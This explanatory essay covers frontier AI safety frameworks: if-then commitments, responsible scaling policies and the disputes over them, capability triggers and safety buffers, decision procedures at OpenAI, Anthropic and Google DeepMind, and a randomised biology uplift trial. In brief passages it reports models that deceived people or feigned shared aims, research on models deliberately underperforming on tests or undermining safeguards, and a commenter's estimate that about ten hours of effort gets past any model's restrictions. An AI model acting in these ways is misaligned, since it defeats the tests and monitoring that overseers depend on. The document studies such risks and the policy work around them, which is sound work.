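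OpenAI also required Astra, whose development it had slowed that summer, to pass an alignment evaluation before more of its staff could use the model. On September 16 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, but it lets outsiders learn from failures that only OpenAI's employees would otherwise have seen.

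*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* followed on September 28. It calls for documentation of technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of past misalignment incidents. Under the 2025 doctrine, a developer went ahead with a system and improved its safeguards as evidence came in, whereas the paper would require the evidence before the developer goes ahead. This puts the burden of proof much closer to where Brundage and MIRI's author wanted it. Iterative deployment still has a role, because much of the evidence about a new system has to come from observing earlier ones, and Pachocki wants developers to build safety cases iteratively as models improve.

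It is unclear how much these proposals bind OpenAI. The company describes them as initial guidelines and is still working on a framework to codify them. It also says that safety cases for AI are hard to make rigorous because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". If each level brings new complexity, lessons from the previous level are less useful than the continuity view suggested.

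On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, extended the idea beyond their own company. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the two do not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They do say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, an ability that Pachocki had said twelve weeks earlier was weakening.

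## If-then commitments as an alternative to pausing

The limits Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026 have the form of an if-then commitment. Researchers worked out this form in 2023, when people were arguing over whether to pause AI development altogether. Those who thought a catastrophe might be close wanted to pause, while those who thought it distant or imaginary saw no reason to. The researchers hoped both sides would accept a promise to pause later if specified conditions were met.

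### Karnofsky's worked example

Holden Karnofsky's September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment describes one such commitment in detail. It applies if an AI model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise.

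If a model meets the condition, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined person from getting such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should neither release the model nor keep a copy. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development as soon as there are signs that a model is getting close to meeting the condition.

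He thinks the promise could be an appealing compromise because people who expect the capability soon can expect strong safeguards soon, while people who think it will never arrive can expect to pay for little more than tests. Suppose, for illustration, that the tests cost 1 unit, the safeguards 50 and an immediate pause 100. Someone who puts the chance of the capability at 2% expects the promise to cost 2 units, and someone who puts it at 80% expects 41. Both expect it to cost less than the pause, and both can support it if they agree that the safeguards would be worth 50 units once the capability existed.

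An unclear test result would strain this agreement. Suppose a model gets a score that is four times as likely if it has the capability as if it doesn't. The sceptic's estimate rises from 2% to about 8%, and the worried person's from 80% to about 94%. They still agree on how to respond to a dangerous model, but not on whether this model is dangerous.

### From METR to Seoul

The evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, made the first general case for such promises in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Anthropic had published its first policy a week earlier, but it wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of a framework that ARC Evals and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano were developing. METR credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on the framing and language.

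METR wanted each policy to name the test results that would make further scaling unsafe and the protections that the developer was relying on. It also wanted the developer to explain how it would catch early signs of danger, whether it was prepared to pause, and how outsiders could check that it kept its commitments. METR thought that adequate protection against some imaginable capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, might require major scientific advances, and that a policy might then commit the developer to an indefinite pause. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. In October 2023 it reworded its passage on this point because some readers worried that people would see the policies as a good substitute for regulation.

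The sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments in May 2024 included Meta, Mistral AI and China's Zhipu as well as the three that already had policies. They promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company set its own thresholds, ideally with advice from its home government, and had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish a framework.

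GovAI counted twelve companies with frameworks in early 2026, so at least four of the sixteen signatories still had none a year after the deadline. Some of the frameworks also left out part of the if-then idea. Karnofsky pointed out in the Carnegie primer that Google DeepMind's first version listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards but didn't match each capability to a safeguard, so the company would decide case by case.

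### Why a promise might succeed where a pause would not

One political argument for if-then commitments is that they cost a company little beyond testing until a model reaches the threshold, whereas a pause costs it money immediately. Evan Hubinger argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that companies and governments are much more willing to give up value they might have in the future than value they already have.

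An if-then commitment gives a developer a commercial reason to prepare. If it can't sell its next model without better safeguards, it needs to have them ready when the model is. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of finishing the ASL-3 safeguards in time. Preparing early shortens the response time because the developer does part of the work before any warning sign appears. If several companies make similar commitments, they may also start to compete on safeguards.

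The last step is regulation. Companies try out tests and safeguards and learn which are practical, which gives lawmakers a workable draft and people who know how to apply it. Hubinger thought governments were good at dealing with a few reckless companies once most of an industry had accepted a standard. In Karnofsky's example timeline from 2024, formal standards and outside audits would start within one to two years, and regulation could come in as little as two years or so, which would be about now.

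A company can easily make an if-then commitment about a future model because it doesn't have to act on it yet, but it may regret the commitment when it does. Writing the commitment into law before then matters because the law would bind both the company and its rivals. Otherwise, the commitment depends on the company's willingness to bear the burden alone.

### The dispute of October 2023

Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who had helped draft its policy, thought people who wanted a pause should support these policies. He argued that if they wanted a pause and not a permanent stop, they must have a condition in mind for ending it, and they could ask developers and governments to write that condition into a policy. He found calls for a "pause" too vague for anyone to act on.

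He thought that, with careful work, developers could reliably test what a model is able to do if it tries, but nobody yet knew how to reliably test what it would try to do. He therefore argued that policies should leave an openly acknowledged gap for models that might be capable of taking over. A developer could not scale any further until researchers learned to understand such models from the inside.

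Siméon Campos (2023) made the opposing case in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. Campos had been studying safety standards in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power, where regulators begin by deciding how much risk is acceptable. American reactor designs must meet a theoretical limit of one case of core damage in 10,000 years. Anthropic's policy listed safeguards for each level of capability but gave no figure for the risk that would remain with them in place. Campos wanted experts to estimate and publish figures such as the yearly chance that a particular country would steal an ASL-3 model.

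He also objected to what he called the "white knight clause", an exception that lets a company carry on if a worse actor might otherwise get ahead, which he said nullifies the commitments. He proposed replacing the name "responsible scaling" with "Voluntary Safety Commitments" because, he said, nobody had shown that such scaling was responsible.

Christiano took a middle position in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He thought very good policies, properly carried out, might cut the risk tenfold, mainly because he expected clearer signs of dangerous capabilities before a catastrophe. He put the chance that Anthropic's first threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%. But he agreed that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction could not reasonably call itself responsible. He wrote that a long, enforced, worldwide pause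 that also covered computing hardware would reduce the risk further, but he saw little prospect of one without much clearer evidence. He was less sure about a pause in the West alone, which might push development into countries with laxer rules and lead to faster catch-up later.

The three were partly comparing the policies with different things. Hubinger compared them with a pause that he thought no government would adopt, and Campos compared them with the standards of a mature industry. Christiano made both comparisons, so he could welcome the policies and still find them inadequate.

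Hubinger's title has aged badly, although his argument was more careful. In early 2025, a reader commented on the post that voluntary policies were unlikely to make any company pause unilaterally, and that only policies backed by regulation could be "pauses done right". Hubinger replied that government action had been the second step of his plan. By 2026, in the discussion of Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he considered that step extremely unlikely and said people should now give his original argument less weight.

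### Rough drafts and better thresholds

Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI* (December 2024) responds to complaints like Campos's about missing rigour. It compares the early policies to the first version of a software product, which a company releases before it is polished and then keeps improving. Nuclear regulators study a limited set of accidents in a familiar kind of machine, but the AI models that worry people most don't exist yet, and there are no incidents to count. Karnofsky expects that perfecting risk management methods before using them would take decades, and that AI companies won't wait. He asks critics to look less at rigour and more at how often a company revises its framework and whether it eventually settles the open questions. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic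 and OpenAI through her.

Campos answered part of this in 2023 by pointing out that nuclear engineers in the 1970s also faced rare accidents they understood poorly, and that their estimates improved because they kept making them. So Karnofsky's preference for starting roughly and improving also supports publishing rough risk estimates, which the early policies did not contain.

Karnofsky tried to make the thresholds less arbitrary. He noted in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) that companies had published theirs without explaining how they chose them. In his view, a good threshold describes a capability that might arrive fairly soon and could plausibly lead to very large damage. As a guide, he looked for a real possibility of losses above $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of losses above $10 billion. The safeguards should also be hard enough to build that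 a developer has to start early, and the description should be clear enough to design a test around.

He also considered how people would react to the first incidents. A model that was very good at fraud might not qualify, because early cases would prompt banks to improve their detection before the losses became enormous. Learning from experience may be enough for a danger like that.

The sketch lists six candidates. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one involving amateurs and the other states with moderate resources. Two concern hacking, and the last two are much cheaper mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. Karnofsky also proposed pairing them with "limit evals", the hardest tests that someone could in principle run within about a year. For weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task of equal difficulty. A model that passed might still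 not be dangerous in the real world, but no practical test would be left to show this, so the developer should arguably treat it as dangerous.

Releasing a policy like software is in some tension with calling it a commitment, because outsiders can rely on a promise only as far as the company is not free to rewrite it. Revision helps when it corrects a badly chosen threshold, but a company can also use it to remove a threshold that has become burdensome.

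### Do the conditions still count once a model meets them?

Some supporters of a pause test if-then commitments by imagining that people had made them in 2020. The conditions for stopping AI development might well have included an AI that deceives people or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done both, and companies have gone on building stronger ones with only short interruptions. These supporters argue that developers should now keep the commitment people would have made, by pausing until safety researchers agree on safeguards and then putting those safeguards in place. In their view, it matters little whether a model fully or only nearly meets a condition, because precautions should begin when a model looks dangerous.

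The argument challenges Karnofsky's compromise, which assumes that when a capability appears, people will generally accept doing what they had said they would do.

The best reply is that nobody made the promise, and that supporters of if-then commitments choose their conditions knowing what has happened since. People in 2020 may have treated deception as an alarm because they expected it to come from a very powerful system. Some of the models that have deceived people were too weak to do much harm, and researchers learned from studying them. Discovering that a warning sign can appear well before the danger is a good reason to revise the condition. Karnofsky himself warned that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 might look ill-conceived within a year or two.

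The "then" in the imagined promise is also indefinite, because safety researchers may not agree for a very long time. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky thought the right course could plausibly be decades of pauses broken up by small steps forward. Many people would reject a promise that could lead to that, so it could not serve as the compromise he had in mind.

This reply is convincing when nobody made the promise in question, but a company could also use it to excuse dropping a promise it did make. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has learned something or is rationalising, unless it wrote down beforehand what would change its mind. Real promises are therefore a better test, and Anthropic provides two examples.

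Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The month that version came out, the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from weapons advice was low, so it kept its promise and switched on the required safeguards, even though the evidence was unclear. The requirements for the next levels were much harder to meet. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching those levels within two years, and Karnofsky, who by then worked there, saw no plausible way to be ready without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. The company dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, before it had declared that any model met the condition.

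Two cases are not many, but they fit the suspicion that developers keep these promises only while doing so does them little harm. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) also describes how the consequences of crossing a threshold began to affect judgments about whether a model had crossed it. Staff knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could badly damage the company, and Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were still below it. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but a promise with severe consequences gives the people who judge the tests a reason to avoid triggering it.

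### Anthropic's own verdict

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, it also assessed the policy's first two and a half years. It judged that the policy had largely succeeded, as hoped, in pushing its own staff to build safeguards and encouraging other companies to adopt similar rules. It had also hoped that each threshold would help people agree about the risks, and that governments would step in by the time the safeguards became too demanding for one company, but it judged that these hopes had mostly not come true.

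The evidence that the policy produced safeguards is fairly good, because Karnofsky can explain how it did. To block weapons advice reliably, engineers had to build classifiers into Anthropic's products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners offering the models elsewhere had to run the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities. They cooperated because the goal was public and the leadership backed it, and Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection otherwise.

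He helped shape the policy he is judging, but he also reports disappointments. He is unsure whether blocking this kind of advice deserved so much effort, and he worries that the focus on protecting model weights drew attention away from more ordinary security work. One commenter doubts the achievement. He estimates that about ten hours of effort will still get past the restrictions on basically any model, though he admits he hasn't studied the question for long.

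Anthropic probably takes a little too much credit for other companies' adoption of similar policies. It says OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a few months. OpenAI did, but Google DeepMind took eight. METR was consulting several parties from the start, and the British government was promoting the idea before its November 2023 summit. A later comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* is more cautious, calling the policy "likely a substantial catalyst".

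Anthropic also counts it as a success that California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish safety frameworks. Karnofsky agrees that the policies influenced these laws, but says no law has come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. He has concluded that, in the present political climate, governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. This is a serious problem for the original argument, which needed lawmakers to write the most expensive promises into law before companies had to keep them alone.

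Anthropic attributes the lack of agreement about risks largely to test results that were more ambiguous than it had expected. Karnofsky thinks the plan was also flawed. He and others had imagined a single threshold that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious risk, yet late enough for the evidence to persuade governments. But the larger the safety buffer, the weaker the evidence of danger when a model reaches the threshold. A company can act on weak evidence by itself, as Anthropic did in May 2025, but it will have trouble convincing anyone else. Setting the threshold lower therefore raises e, the chance that the warning comes in time, but reduces r, the chance of an adequate response, whenever that response depends on governments or rivals.

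People who wanted a pause draw a harsher conclusion. One commenter on Karnofsky's post estimates that about 60% of the talent and money in AI safety went into tests and conditional policies when it could have gone into persuading governments to slow AI down. Other commenters call this an overestimate. Karnofsky replies that he has seen even less political support for an immediate slowdown, so the past three years are stronger evidence against the campaign for a pause than against his own approach. Neither side can show what the other strategy would have achieved with the same effort.

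GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund accept that Anthropic could not have met the highest requirements alone without falling behind. But they argue that if only strong regulation can solve that problem, Anthropic should campaign for it more actively than it has.

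## How a capability trigger works, from threshold to decision

An if-then commitment takes effect only when people inside the company measure a model, judge the result and order a safeguard. The capability trigger is the whole sequence, starting with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. The next steps are a written threshold, tests, a safety buffer, a testing schedule, an internal review, a decision and a safeguard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all follow roughly this order, though each leaves different steps vague.

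### From a threat model to a written threshold

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible route to harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, which for OpenAI means that it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way without frontier AI. Finally, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy, which limits the procedure to dangers where it would be too late to learn from the first failure.

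Requiring capabilities to be measurable leaves some without a threshold. OpenAI studies whether models deliberately underperform in tests or undermine safeguards, which could defeat the rest of the procedure, but it has set no High or Critical level for either ability.

Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to a disaster and defines each Critical Capability Level as the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one of them. These levels cover large-scale manipulation, which OpenAI handles outside its framework.

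It is difficult to turn a threat model into a threshold that people can test against. For example, OpenAI's High level in biology and chemistry covers a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. AI Lab Watch points out that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them, a 10,000-fold difference.

Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research also have a timing problem. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the second criterion a lagging indicator. If the company waits three months before it calls the speedup sustained, it will already have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace.

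Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in July 2026. The company decided that a steady overall rate of AI progress would not count as a doubling, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. It reasoned that a steady trend may continue, whereas the threshold is meant to mark the start of a runaway acceleration. AI could therefore do much of the research without setting off this part of the trigger. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

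### Tests and the safety buffer

OpenAI begins with automated tests and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. It can add "deep dives", such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts, if the results need closer study. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available, because a determined attacker would try to get the same performance. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since people may later find ways to make the same model perform better.

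A developer that sets its trigger exactly at the dangerous level will find out only when a model is already dangerous, even if its tests are reliable, which many researchers doubt. A safety buffer sets the trigger lower. AI Lab Watch describes the buffer as a conservative allowance for what better testing would have found, and complains that OpenAI mentions no buffer and hardly any forecasting. OpenAI does promise to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, but outsiders can't tell how early that will be.

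Google DeepMind has the most explicit system of this kind. It sets "alert thresholds" meant to signal that a model might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches one, experts judge how close it is to the Critical Capability Level and draw up a response. If they conclude that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from that level, the company may change the alert threshold. That is sensible if the threshold was too sensitive, but it also means the company can change a threshold after a model has reached it.

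In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant but less than severe harm. These levels have their own safeguards, so they are more than an early warning of severe harm.

### How long a buffer lasts

Anthropic's early policy specified a numerical buffer in effective compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Effective compute also counts improvements in method. If a new technique achieves the same performance with a tenth of the operations, a developer that adopts it without changing the number of operations raises its effective compute tenfold.

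The early policy called for tests each time effective compute rose fourfold. It also called for a sixfold buffer, so that a model that had just triggered a warning was supposed to need six times as much effective compute before it became dangerous.

How much time this allows depends on the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If training compute also grows fourfold a year, which is an assumption, effective compute grows 6 × 4 = 24-fold. The number of months it takes to grow by a factor k is then

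12 × ln k / ln 24.

For k = 4 this gives about 5.2 months between tests, and for k = 6 the buffer lasts about 6.8 months.

The company may have less than the full 6.8 months to respond. In the worst case, a model passes the alarm level the day after a test, and nobody notices until the next test 5.2 months later, which leaves about 1.5 months of the buffer.

If the pace doubles, which Anthropic defines as making two years of progress in one, effective compute grows 24 × 24 = 576-fold a year. Every interval halves, so tests come 2.6 months apart, the buffer lasts 3.4 months, and the worst case leaves a little over three weeks. For comparison, in August 2026 OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out a Critical rating for Astra to confirming it, although it tightened its monitoring in the meantime.

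The pace of AI progress has changed this much before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of model capabilities has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The index doesn't measure effective compute, so the figures above don't apply exactly, but the speedup shows that a buffer chosen for one period may be too small for the next.

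Testing on fixed dates is even more vulnerable to a change in the pace of growth. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, it rises 4.9-fold in six months, which is within a sixfold buffer. If the pace doubles, it rises 24-fold in six months, four times what the buffer allows. Tests scheduled by compute automatically happen sooner when growth speeds up.

Anthropic's first policy also required tests every three months. In its version log, the company admits that it finished one round three days late. At 24-fold annual growth, effective compute rises by less than 3% in three days, so the delay hardly mattered. More seriously, the company also admits that in one area of risk it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and relied instead on observation and rough predictions. It dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because nobody could yet say with confidence how large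 a buffer should be. The calculation above therefore shows what the buffer would have provided if the tests could have measured it.

### Why raw compute is a weak trigger

A developer could avoid some of these difficulties by triggering safeguards at a fixed number of training operations. It can count operations exactly and knows the planned total before training begins. But the count doesn't reflect improvements in training methods. Even if training compute stopped growing, a sixfold gain in efficiency over one year would use up a sixfold buffer.

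In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations. A trigger for models above 10^26 operations would have missed them.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, considers this very bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. One reply points out that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, so Anthropic's strongest may have used more.

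Compute is more useful for deciding which companies must run tests. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. It is acceptable for a limit this low to cover harmless models, because their developers would only have to test them and meet the other general duties. The limit also goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could use 10^25 operations to match a model that took 10^26 about 15 months earlier.

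OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based partly on a measure closer to ability, a model's loss in pretraining. In this first and most general stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests that developers agree on these limits and not train a model to a loss below each limit until they have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and says that developers may not be testing for them. Such a limit could therefore guard against a danger for which nobody has written a threshold.

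A capability trigger could also respond to acceleration. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster. OpenAI measured this on its own code, so the speed-up may differ for other material.

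The measure does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn much of their problem-solving, and Kaplan thinks a complete system of limits would have to make up for the measure's drawbacks. Companies also divide text into tokens, the units a model predicts, in different ways. If two models predict a page equally well overall, but one company divides it into 50% more tokens, that company's model will have a loss per token that is a third lower. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that a simple comparison would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than OpenAI's.

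A company could also train a model to predict some irrelevant feature of text badly but be extremely capable otherwise. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. They would still welcome a limit on perplexity as one measure among several, partly because it is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

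### What replaced the fixed intervals

The newer policies rely more on events and judgement. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in 2024 because the shorter interval had led staff to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. It now publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed.

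OpenAI tests its models when a release or other change could plausibly take them over a threshold. It may also test during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release, then checks later versions for material gains in capability. It may test more often if progress is fast enough to make its buffer inadequate.

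These arrangements save effort on models that have barely changed. They also require someone to notice a significant change before the full assessment that would confirm it.

### Who reviews the evidence and who decides

At OpenAI, the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. It can find that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. If the model has crossed one, the group also judges whether the planned safeguards are sufficient. The group only makes recommendations. Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and can decide without them, though the board can reverse the decision. AI Lab Watch doubts that an objection from the group or the board would succeed.

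At Anthropic, staff experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They report the decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Both must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

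Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without saying who that is. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, describes the governance section as thin, with little external accountability.

After the decision, the company has to put a safeguard in place, but companies have specified less about safeguards than about thresholds. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It announced the update on August 18, 2026, 11 days after finding that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Google DeepMind may also wait until a model reaches a level before choosing specific measures. Anthropic no longer lists controls for future levels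 because it found such lists too rigid. Waiting lets a company fit the safeguard to the actual danger, but the response then takes longer because the company still has to design the safeguard.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025), under revision since August 2026 | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Dangers with thresholds | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
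| Early warning | No stated buffer; work on safeguards starts when a model looks likely to cross | No fixed buffer since October 2024 | Early warning tests and alert thresholds; Tracked Capability Levels for lesser harms |
| Assessment | Before releases that could cross a threshold; sometimes during development | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months; extra analysis for much stronger models | Before a new model's first outside release; again after material gains |
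| Final decision | Chief executive or designee; board can reverse | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Unnamed "governance function" |
| Safeguards | High: before release. Critical: during development too | Keeps at least its ASL-3 protections; stronger measures are partly recommendations for the industry | Remaining risk must be acceptable before release, with a safety case at Critical Capability Levels |
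| Models used only inside | High in cybersecurity: protection against misalignment for large-scale use. Critical: safeguards regardless of release plans | Published analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater misalignment or research risks | Review before high-risk use at AI research and misalignment levels; none required at misuse levels |

### Models used only inside the company

A schedule tied to release can miss months of internal use, so the companies have added separate rules for internal use. OpenAI's framework covers AI agents that only its staff use, if they substantially advance the frontier. At the High level, only cybersecurity clearly requires safeguards against misalignment. A model rated High for speeding up AI research needs stronger security controls, but AI Lab Watch would also like its internal use to require safeguards against misalignment. In August 2026,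 OpenAI went further and required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

Google DeepMind's rules for internal use depend on the danger. The company doesn't require the safeguards for its misuse levels during internal use, reasoning that background checks and access restrictions already deal with malicious employees. But a model that can automate research may do damage without a malicious employee, and Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company would extend its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of such models. Further development can continue without that review.

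Anthropic's rule for internal models mainly requires the company to publish an analysis. It must do so within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, it rises by about 30% in that time. The company may make this determination well after its staff started using the model.

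## Whether tests can show that a threshold has been crossed

A capability trigger depends on test results that people can interpret, and in biology Anthropic found that it often couldn't interpret them. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either.

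Passing a test becomes weaker evidence of danger when harmless models start to pass it too. Suppose that experts initially think a model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and that a dangerous model always passes. If only 10% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the probability of danger from 50% to about 91%. If 90% of harmless models pass, it raises the probability only to about 53%. In both cases, a fail would still show that the model is harmless, but models now rarely fail.

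A more realistic test, in which beginners do laboratory work with a model's help, could tell the experts more.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest randomised trial of this kind up to that point. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what they could do when no filter blocked their answers.

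Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus and received goals but no instructions. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, a gap just short of statistical significance. It also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

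The trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is also hard to compare with a threshold. Karnofsky's example commitment applied once a model gave a malicious person more than a 10% chance of success. A standard 95% confidence interval for four successes in 77 is roughly 2% to 13%, so the trial couldn't rule out a 10% success rate even for this simplified exercise.

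The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or join the steps into one project. It was harder in others, because they worked alone for at most 156 hours, whereas Karnofsky imagined someone with six months to spare. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

The trial's results were also out of date when they appeared. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a newer model while the trial was running, and the paper came out on February 18, 2026, almost eight months after the first session. If effective compute grew 24-fold a year, as assumed earlier, it would have risen about eightfold in that time. A developer that waited for a trial like this one before acting would have exceeded the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's early policy.

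### How a test can mislead

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. If testers do it badly, the model looks weaker than it is. In the AI group of the Boston trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and some hardly used the models at all. Yet those who used them more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suspect that beginners often don't know what to ask or can't recognise a wrong answer. The trial may therefore fairly estimate what untrained people could do with AI in 2025 but understate what they could do with practice.

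Automated tests have the same weakness. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on FrontierML, a benchmark made by Induction Labs, when testers allowed them more computing power and data. The score therefore depends partly on the tester's budget, and a well-funded attacker may be able to spend more.

Other tests have become too easy to distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one, because both score close to the maximum. Researchers call these tests saturated. If one model would solve 99% of a large set of tasks and a far more capable one 99.9%, they will often get the same score on a test of 100 of those tasks. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second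 Risk Report.

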